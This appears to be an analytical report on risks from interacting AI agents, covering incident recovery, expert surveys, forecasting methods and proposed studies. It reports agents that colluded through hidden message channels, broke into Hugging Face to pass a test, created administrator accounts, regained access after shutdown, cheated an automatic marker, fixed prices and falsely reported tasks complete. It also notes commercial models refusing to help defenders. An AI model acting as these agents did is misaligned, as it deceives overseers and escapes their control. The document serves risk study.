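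In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed that it had shut down everything running on the family of research models involved, but it had missed one version, which it shut down on 29 July. Containment took one day, four days or ten, depending on whether one counts to the first measures, the main shutdown or the shutdown of the last known model.

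Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days of that period inside the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. According to *SEC536*, a SANS security course, the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. None of these sources gives a completion date for the work.

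AI made part of the repair much faster. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. The first models it tried, from commercial providers, refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run themselves. Teams that test their tools beforehand can avoid losing time to such refusals during an emergency.

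### What recovery drills would measure

A company can measure how quickly it recovers by planting a harmless fault at a recorded time without telling the staff on duty. Detection time should run until someone recognises the problem, not just until an alert appears, because staff can see an alert and misjudge it. Containment time should run until the fault stops affecting new agents, a point testers may be able to identify only afterwards.

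Recovery needs at least two separate time measurements. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes internal states, which a system can rebuild from saved versions, from effects on the outside world, which someone has to compensate for. Staff might reset a purchasing agent's memory in a minute and spend a week returning the drugs it ordered. Slow detection makes both jobs harder. If a fault goes unnoticed for 11 days, restoring the last clean copy also discards the good work from those 11 days, unless staff can separate it from the bad.

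The testers should check the state of the system themselves, because an agent's report that it has removed a fault could be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, files and lasting memory, and in several cases an agent reported a task as complete when it was not. *MeshHeal* (2026) points out that once a system isolates a faulty agent by routing work around it, the system gets no new evidence on whether that agent has recovered. Staff would have to give the agent test work before letting it back in.

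A drill should continue after everything looks normal, because a fault can return from a saved message, an agent's memory, a backup or a habit learned in training. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. If each repair takes 10 hours, staff will spend an average of 12.5 hours on a fault that returns after 20% of repairs, and 50 hours on one that returns after 80%.

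The slowest responses deserve as much attention as the average because growth compounds. Suppose the number of affected agents doubles every 2 hours. If every response takes 12 hours, the number grows 64-fold. If half of responses take 2 hours and half take 22, the average is still 12 hours, but the number doubles in the first half and grows 2,048-fold in the second. Average growth is then 1,025-fold, unless too few unaffected agents remain for it to continue at that rate. A company should therefore report the full range of recovery times, including failures it did not recover from during the drill.

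A handful of drills will also miss the slow cases. By the 3/n rule, if recovery takes no longer than a day in each of about 60 independent drills, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of recoveries would take longer. Some drills should happen at night and at weekends. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

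Small drills can also be misleading because people can repair only so much at once. If a team restores ten agents an hour, 64 agents take less than a working day, but 640 take 64 hours of continuous work. If the same fault hits many companies at once, they may all need the same outside specialists, so each could take longer to recover than it did when tested alone.

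## Why so few probability estimates have been published

Few people have estimated the probability that interacting agents will cause a catastrophe. Most surveys and forecasting tournaments have covered AI risk as a whole. One large survey included a separate question about interacting agents, but the experts answered it in late 2025, before Moltbook opened and before the attack on Hugging Face.

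### The survey that asked

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after reading the group's anonymous answers and reasons. The questions covered 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines more than 1,700 risks from published lists. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew about, and 109 said they knew about "multi-agent risks". That category's definition closely resembles the Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy. It covers harm from agents' incentives, such as collusion, and from the structure of the group, such as cascading failures.

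MIT FutureTech, one of the research groups behind the survey, has published the wording. Experts answered the question "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk between 2025 and 2030 by dividing 100 points among five levels. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm, such as several countries without power. The experts answered once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

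With those efforts, the average probability of a catastrophe from multi-agent risks was between 5% and 10%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or above, and five stayed above 10%. Without the efforts, the experts expected worse harm from every risk and put 18 of the 24 at 10% or more. MIT's *Delphi findings* has interactive charts of the answers for each risk.

This is the closest to a published estimate, but it is better evidence of how worried these experts were than of how likely a catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated against real events. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35% for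 an AI catastrophe by 2030. But those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths rather than one million, so the gap doesn't show how far the experts overestimated the risk, if they did.

An average can also hide disagreement, and the experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. If, for example, 90 of the 109 gave a catastrophe a 1% chance and the other 19 gave it 40%, the average would be 7.8%, even though most of them said 1%.

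### Forecasts about AI as a whole

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then directly from AI. The survey also covered a smaller AI harm event, losses from cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on AI models. None of these topics is specific to interacting agents. An earlier round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covered AI's overall effect on society and how soon certain capabilities will arrive.

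Public forecasting sites have questions on related subjects, but some have few forecasters. For example, Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024), which concerns what a single model could do, had forecasts from only two people by early 2025.

Forecasters can produce useful estimates of a new danger when the question is specific enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI models reached certain test scores, or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The experts thought that some test results would mean a substantially higher risk. These forecasts were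 about a countable outcome in a fixed year, and were linked to things that researchers can already measure. Nobody has published equivalent forecasts for multi-agent failure.

### No agreed event and no base rate

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a forecaster needs to know what would count as one. The Delphi survey classes both a $100 billion loss and human extinction as catastrophic. The losses in the 2010 flash crash were ten times that financial threshold but lasted only a few minutes. Two experts could agree that agents will cause another such crash and still disagree about whether to call it catastrophic. The scale also has no category for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins.

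The prediction market *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, based on a magazine columnist's prediction for 2025, avoids this problem because its creator promised to accept the columnist's verdict even if others disagreed. At one point the market gave a 40% chance, but that figure partly reflects traders' guesses about what the columnist would count as "real".

A single probability for all multi-agent failure may also be the wrong thing to estimate, because it would average over very different systems. Darius and colleagues argue that risks depend on the domain, since agents that run a power grid can fail in ways that agents in a welfare office can't. Their study identifies risks through scenarios, which can show how a blackout might happen but not how often to expect one. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds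 for Multi-Agent AI Governance* still listed shared terminology among the field's needs.

Because there is no agreed definition of the event, even the number of known cases is uncertain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, treats the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki as two cases of OpenAI's agents setting up their own way to communicate. Adding OpenAI's first message board and the messages that agents in AISI's test left on GitHub makes four. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, describes at least six separate channels in that incident alone, so counting channels rather than incidents gives nine or more. To turn any of these counts into a rate, a forecaster would also need the missing figures for exposure.

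### Agents that do not exist yet

Most people want an estimate for the coming years, but the evidence comes from past agents. If the number of interactions between agents triples every year, two thirds of all interactions over five years would take place in the final year and less than 1% in the first. A failure rate measured in the first year would then be little help in estimating total failures unless it stayed the same as the agents changed. More capable agents may recognise faults better, but they may also find new channels or hide their actions.

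This makes the Delphi survey's five-year horizon hard to forecast over. Saeri and colleagues chose five years as a compromise, short enough for experts to use current trends and long enough for AI to change substantially. In late 2025, the evidence for trends in multi-agent risk came mostly from laboratory results.

### Data that only companies have

Much of the evidence needed to make forecasts, and to check them afterwards, is in developers' private logs. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious incident next year, and a 40% chance that the public would learn of it if it happened. A forecast question that counts only published incidents then has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". Anyone who reads that 20% as the chance of an incident will underestimate it by more than half.

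A question can also be settled before all the incidents it covers are known. One about incidents up to the end of June 2026, settled on 1 July, would have missed the German wiki case, which became public only in September.

### One failure under several headings

The Delphi survey has separate categories for misalignment, AI security, dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks, but the attack on Hugging Face could fit any of them. It could count as misalignment, for example, because the agents were trying to cheat. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 was both a cyberattack by people and a case in which several agents together got past safeguards.

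The experts' comments show the same overlap. One described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Another suspected that millions of interacting agents could be how people lose control over important decisions, a risk that has its own category among the 24. A third used the number for multi-agent risks but labelled it "ineffective alignment of AI with human values and goals".

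MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities into one figure. The experts gave the five risks they rated most severe probabilities of 21.5%, 16.6%, 21.0%, 18.0% and 12.8% if nothing changes. Adding these gives 90%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. If all five described the same catastrophe, the chance would be 21.5%. The survey can't show which of these figures is closest, because nobody asked the experts how much the risks overlap.

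It would be better to ask how much the total risk would fall if agents could not affect one another. This applies Yang and colleagues' check for emergent failures to a forecast. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and agents would interact in half of those cases. A survey might then attribute 5 percentage points to multi-agent risk. But if many of those catastrophes would happen anyway, so that preventing the interaction would only lower the total to 8%, interaction adds 2 points.

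### Multiplying four uncertain factors

With no direct record of catastrophes, a forecaster could split the probability into factors, estimate each one separately and multiply them. The example below uses four factors with invented numbers. The top of each 90% interval (the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten) is 10 times the bottom.

| Factor | Best guess | 90% interval | What the published data offers |
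|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions a year | 1 billion | 320 million to 3.2 billion | No total |
| Faults per interaction | 1 in a million | 1 in 3.2 million to 1 in 320,000 | Rates from tests, mostly of single agents |
| Share of faults that escape containment | 1 in 100 | 1 in 320 to 1 in 32 | Small experiments and simulations |
| Share of escaped faults that become a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 320 | Nothing |

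The best guesses multiply to 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century. Each guess's interval spans a factor of 10, which is 1 unit on a scale of powers of ten. If each factor is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the errors in the four guesses are independent, the product's interval is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 units wide. That is a factor of 100, from one catastrophe in 1,000 years to one in 10 years.

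If the errors all move together, the widths add up to 4, so the interval spans a factor of 10,000, from one catastrophe in 10,000 years to one every year. A few very high possibilities also pull the average up, to about 2.7 times the best guess if the errors are independent and about 50 times if they move together. Two people who agree on every line of the table could therefore report an average of 0.027 catastrophes a year or 0.5, depending on whether they treat the errors as independent.

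Errors in the fault rate and in the share of faults that escape containment could well go in the same direction. If companies miss many incidents, they are probably most likely to miss the ones that evade monitoring, which would make both estimates too low. Other errors cancel out. Counting every trivial mistake as a fault raises the fault rate but lowers the share that escapes, so the product of the two may hardly change.

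The tenfold intervals are probably too narrow for some of these factors. No one has measured how often an escaped fault becomes a catastrophe, and a realistic interval for that share might span a factor of 1,000. If the errors are independent, the product's interval would then span a factor of about 2,900. Measuring the other three factors perfectly would only reduce that to 1,000. Spread within a group of agents is just as hard to estimate, because no one has measured contact and recovery rates in real use.

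### Percentages that measure something else

In August 2026, Cotra published a personal assessment of the July attack on Hugging Face. She wrote that, compared with the cheating on tests that was publicly known six months before, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage describes how far along a scale the attack falls, not the probability of a takeover. Her scale runs from a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file to agents taking over an AI company and using it to gain much wider power. Cotra put the attack past the midpoint because of how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived.

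We can't turn a distance into a probability without knowing how likely agents are to go further. The second half could be much harder than the first, or developers could stop the trend. Cotra's scale also has no unit, so someone else with the same evidence might put the attack a tenth of the way along. Her judgement still deserves weight, because she had read logs that very few outsiders have seen, and the attack's scale and the agents' willingness to take risks for one another surprised her.

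Her forecasts are separate from the 50%, and she did not put probabilities on them. She thinks that within six months the most advanced agents will likely be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. She finds it plausible that such an operation could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually lead to a takeover. The six-month forecast is only that agents will be able to take the first step, not that they will take it. Some readers thought she expected a takeover within that time.

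Survey figures can mislead in a similar way. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But it had asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

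### Whether to publish a number anyway

The case against publishing an estimate is that readers would remember the number and forget how little evidence supports it. If someone published "1% a year" from the four-factor example, the figure would soon appear in speeches without its interval. An estimate could also make one risk look acceptable and another intolerable because of a minor choice in wording. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, but that small changes to their harm scale could move a risk across that line.

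Decisions about safeguards already imply a probability, even if no one has written it down. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent a cascade that does $100 billion of damage. The safeguard pays for itself if the annual chance of the cascade is above 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. A government that rejects it on cost alone is acting as if the chance were lower.

Even a very wide range can help with such a decision. If the range is from one cascade in 1,000 years to one in 10 years, all of it is above the break-even point, and more research is unlikely to change the decision. If the range is from one in 10,000 years to one a year, it includes the break-even point, and better measurements might be worth paying for before the government decides.

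A stated range is also useful because evidence can show that it is wrong. Suppose someone predicts between one and ten serious failures a year, and two years pass without any. If observers would have noticed such failures, a rate of ten a year is practically ruled out, and even at a rate of one a year, there was only a 14% chance of seeing none. The same two years would not clearly contradict someone who had only called the risk "serious".

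The reply seems stronger for incidents that might happen every few years than for a catastrophe, because forecasters will see enough of those incidents to correct a bad range fairly soon. The range for a catastrophe depends mostly on a factor for which there is no data, so a published estimate should at least state that factor separately so that readers can substitute their own guess.

### Questions with answers by the end of 2027

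Forecasters could start with smaller events that people can check, such as those in the questions below. Trying these questions on the two best-documented cases of 2026 shows whether the wording works.

| Will this happen by 31 December 2027? | Attack on Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 agents take part in unauthorised action against an outside organisation | Yes | Unclear, because agents chose their own names |
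| Agents from at least two developers influence one another in such an incident | No | No |
| Interaction among agents in ordinary use causes a loss of at least $10 million that nobody intended | No | No |
| The developer publishes how many agents it launched in the runs where the incident happened | No | No |

Each question should also name the evidence that counts, such as a report by the developer, a regulator or an investigator with access to the logs. For the third question, that evidence should also show that the loss would have been much smaller without the interaction. A small panel that includes both sceptics and proponents could decide unclear cases. The panel should wait perhaps six months after the closing date, so that incidents outsiders discover late still count.

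Conditional questions would make it easier to forecast risks from systems that are still changing. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a $10 million loss if agents make fewer than 1% of purchases on a large marketplace, and again if they make more than 20%. The difference would show how much the forecast depends on agents' share of purchases. An estimate could be checked only if its condition came true.

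Such questions may do little to settle the argument about catastrophe. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it, and looked for questions that might bring their views closer. The median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points in their forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The institute estimated that one of the best questions with an answer by 2030 would close that gap by only about 1.2 points, or 5%. Questions about multi-agent failure may do better, because part of that dispute is about whether people can contain failures that are already happening. But their answers will probably improve estimates of ordinary incidents much sooner than estimates of a catastrophe.

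## Results that would move sceptics and proponents

Proponents and sceptics rely on quite different claims, so a result that tests one side's argument may be irrelevant to the other's.

### Why proponents expect worse

Anderson's August 2026 essay makes the worried side's case most fully. It starts from the claim that groups of agents often lack safety properties that every member has. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can form a group that doesn't. In an invented example, every hospital purchasing agent stops when a person tells it to, but also has instructions to finish colleagues' abandoned orders, so stopping one agent only moves its order to the next. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitoring each agent's record separately fails when someone splits a harmful job among several agents. In *When AIs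 Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Harry Law likewise argue that making models well behaved one at a time isn't enough.

Anderson also worries that many agents could go wrong at once even if none has long held a secret goal. Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it shows no sign of pursuing the same hidden aim everywhere. That argument would offer little reassurance if something in a shared environment, such as a code base that thousands of agents work on, could make them all harmful at once.

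The most speculative part of the case is the claim that groups formed against their operators' wishes will tend to have ambitious goals. Anderson credits the core of this argument to a post by Hu and Mallen on the indirect takeover risk from agent swarms. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, goals that require more influence should spread furthest. If operators keep shutting such groups down, the groups that survive will be the most persistent and best hidden.

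The evidence for this last argument is mixed, as Anderson says. The July agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, but they never pursued much more than passing their test. Other agents may also be more likely to reject an ambitious goal, since in the mind-virus experiments the idea of AI supremacy spread among fewer models than harmless ideas did. The claim that safe agents can form an unsafe group has much better support, but it doesn't imply that the resulting failures will be large.

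### Why sceptics expect repairable faults

The computer scientist Newport replies in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that the July attack reveals a problem with one kind of system. Newport expects an agent that runs for thousands of steps with powerful tools and no supervision to end up pursuing a garbled version of its original goal, but considers most other AI systems predictable and controllable. Newport therefore argues that companies should stop experimenting with such unsupervised agents and that regulators should make companies liable for the damage.

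Newport first described the July swarm as the ordinary kind, in which a main agent launches helpers for parts of its task. After reading METR's account, Newport added a correction on 1 September, saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. The correction doesn't affect the proposed remedy, but it brings Newport's description closer to Anderson's, because no one had meant these agents to work together.

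Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company more directly, saying that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical more broadly. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being a separate species with its own aims. Someone who holds that view would naturally treat a group of agents as another complex system that people build and operate, and expect ordinary safety engineering to work on it.

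Khlaaf may well be right about July, but preventable accidents are still a danger if companies keep failing to prevent them. In early July, OpenAI repaired the software store its agents shared and restarted testing, but the leaders of its incident response had not realised that agents were using the store to exchange messages. Agents were doing so again by the next day. Newport expects "real damage" from these systems and doesn't argue that failures will stay small. The claim that failures will stay bounded therefore depends heavily on whether companies adopt the remedies, which researchers can check.

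The proponents' argument also has a gap. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog accepted that the July attack showed an extreme pursuit of one goal in one test. The commenter found the further steps, to a lasting drive for power and then a takeover, coherent but said the attack did not establish them.

The result of at least one experiment should matter to both sides. OpenAI had trained its research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Newport notes that this training might have made the messages between agents somewhat expected, and Anderson agrees that the behaviour would be less worrying if such training largely explains it. OpenAI could train an otherwise similar model without the collaboration training and repeat the July test in a properly sealed environment. If the agents still built a message board, it would be much harder to attribute the behaviour to that one training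 choice. If they didn't, other developers could try leaving out collaboration training, which would be a fairly simple remedy.

### How far a result should move each side

A likelihood ratio is applied by converting a probability into odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting back. Suppose a sceptic sees a 2% chance that interacting agents pose a large danger, and a proponent sees a 50% chance. A study then finds something five times as probable if the danger is large as if it is small. The sceptic's odds rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%, and the proponent's rise from 50:50 to 250:50, a probability of about 83%.

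The sceptic and the proponent have both moved as far as the evidence justifies, but the gap between them has grown from 48 percentage points to 74. A second independent result of the same strength would take the sceptic to 34% and the proponent to 96%, and a third would take them to 72% and 99%. Three equally strong results in the other direction would take the proponent from 50% to below 1%. So people can reasonably disagree long after good evidence starts to arrive, but a handful of strong results should bring them fairly close together.

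These calculations only work if the results are independent. If a second laboratory repeats the same test on the same model, both sides will expect the same result, so the ratio for the repeat will be close to one. A test on another developer's model, with different tasks, would provide much more evidence.

The two sides can also disagree about the ratio. A proponent might think the July attack was far more probable if groups of agents are very dangerous than if they are not. Someone who agrees with Khlaaf would expect such an attack wherever a company neglected basic engineering, whatever the wider danger. Honest estimates are hard to tell from convenient ones after the event, so each side should write down both probabilities before the study starts.

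Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, came close to doing this by accident. A few weeks before the July investigation became public, Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, and explained his doubts about Greenblatt's account of how people might lose control of AI. Patel doubted that an AI would start an elaborate conspiracy to pass a test, that copies with other tasks would join it, and that none of them would report it. Patel later wrote that the attack had provided counterexamples to all these objections.

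This is a good example of someone changing their view for a stated reason. But Patel's objections were mostly about what agents would be willing to do. A sceptic who already expected agents to cheat together, but expects people to stop them in time, has less reason to change their view.

### Results that both sides expect

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counts three major incidents in which agents evaded containment and took unauthorised action. A fourth that ended with little damage would probably change few minds. Sceptics would say that people had dealt with it, and proponents would say that it could have gone further. Both sides would have expected such an incident, so it would be barely more likely if the proponents were right than if the sceptics were. Someone who gave the proponents' view a 2% chance of being right would hardly change that estimate.

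People have already interpreted the July attack in both ways. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited, but also quoted Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, calling the incident an "inflection point in AI safety". Both can be true, because Saxe was talking about what the models can now do.

A long run of contained faults is more informative than a short one. Suppose sceptics think that people contain 99.9% of serious faults and proponents think 99%. Ten contained faults in a row are only 1.09 times as probable if the sceptics are right, but 300 in a row are about 15 times as probable. This assumes that the faults are independent and that someone counts every fault, including those that escaped.

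It also matters how each incident ended. Most of the July agents stopped for unknown reasons, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, so that part of the attack can't count as a success or failure of containment. An incident that a monitor stopped automatically, after the agents had tried to evade it, would be much better evidence for the sceptics.

An incident of a new kind would also be more informative than a repeat. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of rogue activity. Agents have already broken out of their test environments and broken into other systems, but full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical. Another example of the first two should hardly change the view of a sceptic who has accounted for them, but a confirmed case of either of the others should change it a lot.

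A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against the danger if the predicted yearly risk is small. Suppose a proponent is 50% confident that the danger is real and thinks that, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 2% each year. An uneventful year was 98% likely even if the danger is real, so it should lower the proponent's confidence only to 49.5%. Halving the odds would take about 34 such years. A proponent who expected a 30% chance each year should roughly halve the odds after two. Sceptics can fairly use quiet years against people who predict an imminent disaster, but hardly at all against those who predict a small yearly risk or one that grows as agents interact more.

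Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn against a similar mistake on their own side. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that readers nudged towards the "normal technology" view by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood that view.

Cascades that researchers stage with susceptible agents can be weak evidence too. Suppose a team tries 40 combinations of model and harmful message and publishes the one that spreads best. If each combination independently has a 5% chance of spreading, at least one will spread 87% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, at least one will almost certainly spread, so a published cascade is only about 1.15 times as likely in this more dangerous case. Proponents can correctly say that it proves a cascade is possible, but sceptics can rightly object that the team went looking for one.

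The same experiment becomes very informative if the team reports all 40 attempts. Eight successes are about 270 times more probable if each attempt has a 20% chance of success than if it has a 5% chance. The choice of agents would still matter, but readers could see how much searching the successes took.

Sceptics and proponents also disagree about what striking quotations from agents show. Newport points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and that models sometimes repeat science-fiction tropes from their training data. A reader replied that describing agents as having beliefs and goals can still produce predictions. If the July agents broke into Hugging Face because they believed a scorer would check their methods, agents without that belief should hack much less. An experimenter could test this by truthfully telling half of the agents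 that nothing will check how they got their answers. If the hacking continues unchanged, the quotations were a poor guide to its cause.

### The same agents, together and alone

To find out what interaction contributes, researchers need to compare a group of interacting agents with the same number of agents working alone, on the same tasks and the same total budget. Otherwise a larger number of agents, or more computing, could explain the difference. Suppose that 30 out of 100 interacting agents take a forbidden shortcut, compared with 20 out of 100 working alone. Interaction then accounts for 10 of the 30, and testing agents one at a time would have warned of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

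A bug-finding test by Anthropic shows how much a result can depend on what it is compared with. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. When Anthropic used the standard method of assigning separate agents to particular sections of the code, those agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

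| Comparison | Interacting agents | Separate agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flaws per million tokens, in the core code only | About 4.9 | 3.2 | About 1.5 |

The last row covers only the core code because the separate agents were told to concentrate there, while about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on the core code. The remaining difference could be chance, since a count of 21 is consistent with a true yield of 2.0 to 4.9 flaws per million tokens. But the row counts all the group's tokens, including those it used elsewhere, so it may understate how well the group did on the core code.

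A proponent could accurately quote 12.7, and a sceptic could accurately quote "comparable". The last row seems the fairest of the three for judging whether interaction itself helps, but choosing where to search may be one of a group's strengths. To find out, Anthropic would have to let the separate agents search anywhere too. The methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed nine of the 21 despite using about four times as many tokens. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated groups will eventually do better than uncoordinated search.

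In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents did worse than a single agent at choosing between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, and these together favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The gap shows how much information the discussion lost, but this isn't an equal-budget comparison, because no member of the group started with everything the single agent knew.

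Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 mathematics agents that had no comparison with agents working alone. The agents were working together on 71 problems when, after 57 minutes, one found a way to cheat the automatic marker. The trick spread through a shared library, and within another 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

A rough calculation suggests that agents working alone would have found the trick much less often. The 100 agents had worked for 95 agent-hours before the first discovery. At that rate, they would have made about half a discovery in the next 27 minutes, or 45 agent-hours. But a rate based on one discovery is unreliable, and the agents may have had more reason to cheat once only the hard problems remained. It is also unclear how many agents cheated, since one agent might have faked all 34 false solutions. Researchers could settle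 this by running a control group of agents working alone and counting the agents that used the trick.

Closing a communication channel can leave agents interacting in other ways. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell identical goods, the agents agreed on minimum prices as soon as they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Researchers who closed only the private channel as a control would wrongly conclude that interaction made little difference. Hiding rivals' prices would be a better one, but it would also remove ordinary competition, so researchers would need a competitive price as a benchmark.

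### Five studies worth agreeing on in advance

The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and the two sides would have to settle their own before anyone saw a result. The gap between each pair is deliberate, since a result in between should move neither side very far. "Serious" could mean, for instance, a loss of at least $10 million.

| Study | Result that should worry a sceptic | Result that should reassure a proponent | Likely objection |
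|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate: companies log a year of interactions between agents in ordinary use, and count serious failures that disappear in a rerun without the interaction | More than 1 per 10 million interactions | None in 300 million | Companies miss some failures and hide others |
| Correlated actions: agents from five developers face the same 10,000 stressful situations, and each does harm in about 1% of them | Two agents from different developers both do harm in 20 or more, on average | They both do harm in 2 or fewer | Such situations may be rare in real use |
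| Spread across developers: researchers release faults from real logs into groups that mix developers' agents, with the usual safeguards | R is clearly above 1 | R is below 0.5, even at the top of its 95% range | Agents in real use may have more contacts, or fewer |
| Containment: researchers release 300 randomly chosen faults, each into a fresh population | 15 or more escape | None escapes, and larger populations do no worse | Future faults may not resemble past ones |
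| Recovery drills: staff face 60 planted faults without warning | 6 or more take longer than a day to repair, or come back | Staff repair all 60 within a day, and none comes back within a month | Planted faults may be easier to repair than real ones |

Sceptics already expect frequent small failures, so the incident study should worry them only if it counts serious ones. The studies of spread and containment address the central disagreement most directly, because they test whether a small failure can grow into a large one. In the study of correlated actions, independent agents would average one joint failure, so an average of 20 would be hard to attribute to chance. Good recovery times would not offset a bad result on spread, since a fault can affect every agent well within a day.

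The objections in the last column limit how much even a very large study can change anyone's mind. Suppose a proponent thinks there is a 30% chance that the containment test would miss a danger that exists in real use. A perfect result is then at most 1/0.3, or 3.3, times as probable if the danger is small as if it is large. Even with 30,000 trials, that can lower a 50% belief that the danger is large no further than 23%. Likewise, a sceptic who thinks there is a 20% chance that unrealistic conditions would produce an alarming result even if the danger is small can't reasonably raise a 2% belief above about 9%.

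Once a study is reasonably large, it makes more sense to spend money on answering objections to it than on running more trials. In the incident study, an outside tester could plant harmless failures and see how many the company finds. If it finds 60 out of 100, it probably misses a substantial share of real failures too, and the observed rate needs correcting. In the containment study, proponents could choose some of the faults and sceptics could choose some of the safeguards. A proponent who picked the hardest faults would find it difficult to dismiss a good result by saying the test was too easy.

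### Do trends matter more than current levels?

Trends probably matter more than current levels in the argument about catastrophe, because both sides are mostly arguing about agents that don't exist yet. If R is 0.4 today and rises by 25% with each new generation of models, it will pass 1 at the fifth new generation, although cascades will die out in every test before then. A system with an R of 0.8 that falls by 10% each generation looks worse today but will keep getting safer. However, a company deciding whether to connect its agents this month should care more about the current level.

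Anthropic's experiments suggest that newer models do better in several ways. In one experiment, an agent relied on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. When the lying agent lied most often, Mythos 5 still decided correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models were also better at getting their changes accepted when up to 80 agents built a game together. These trends favour the sceptics, although Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents.

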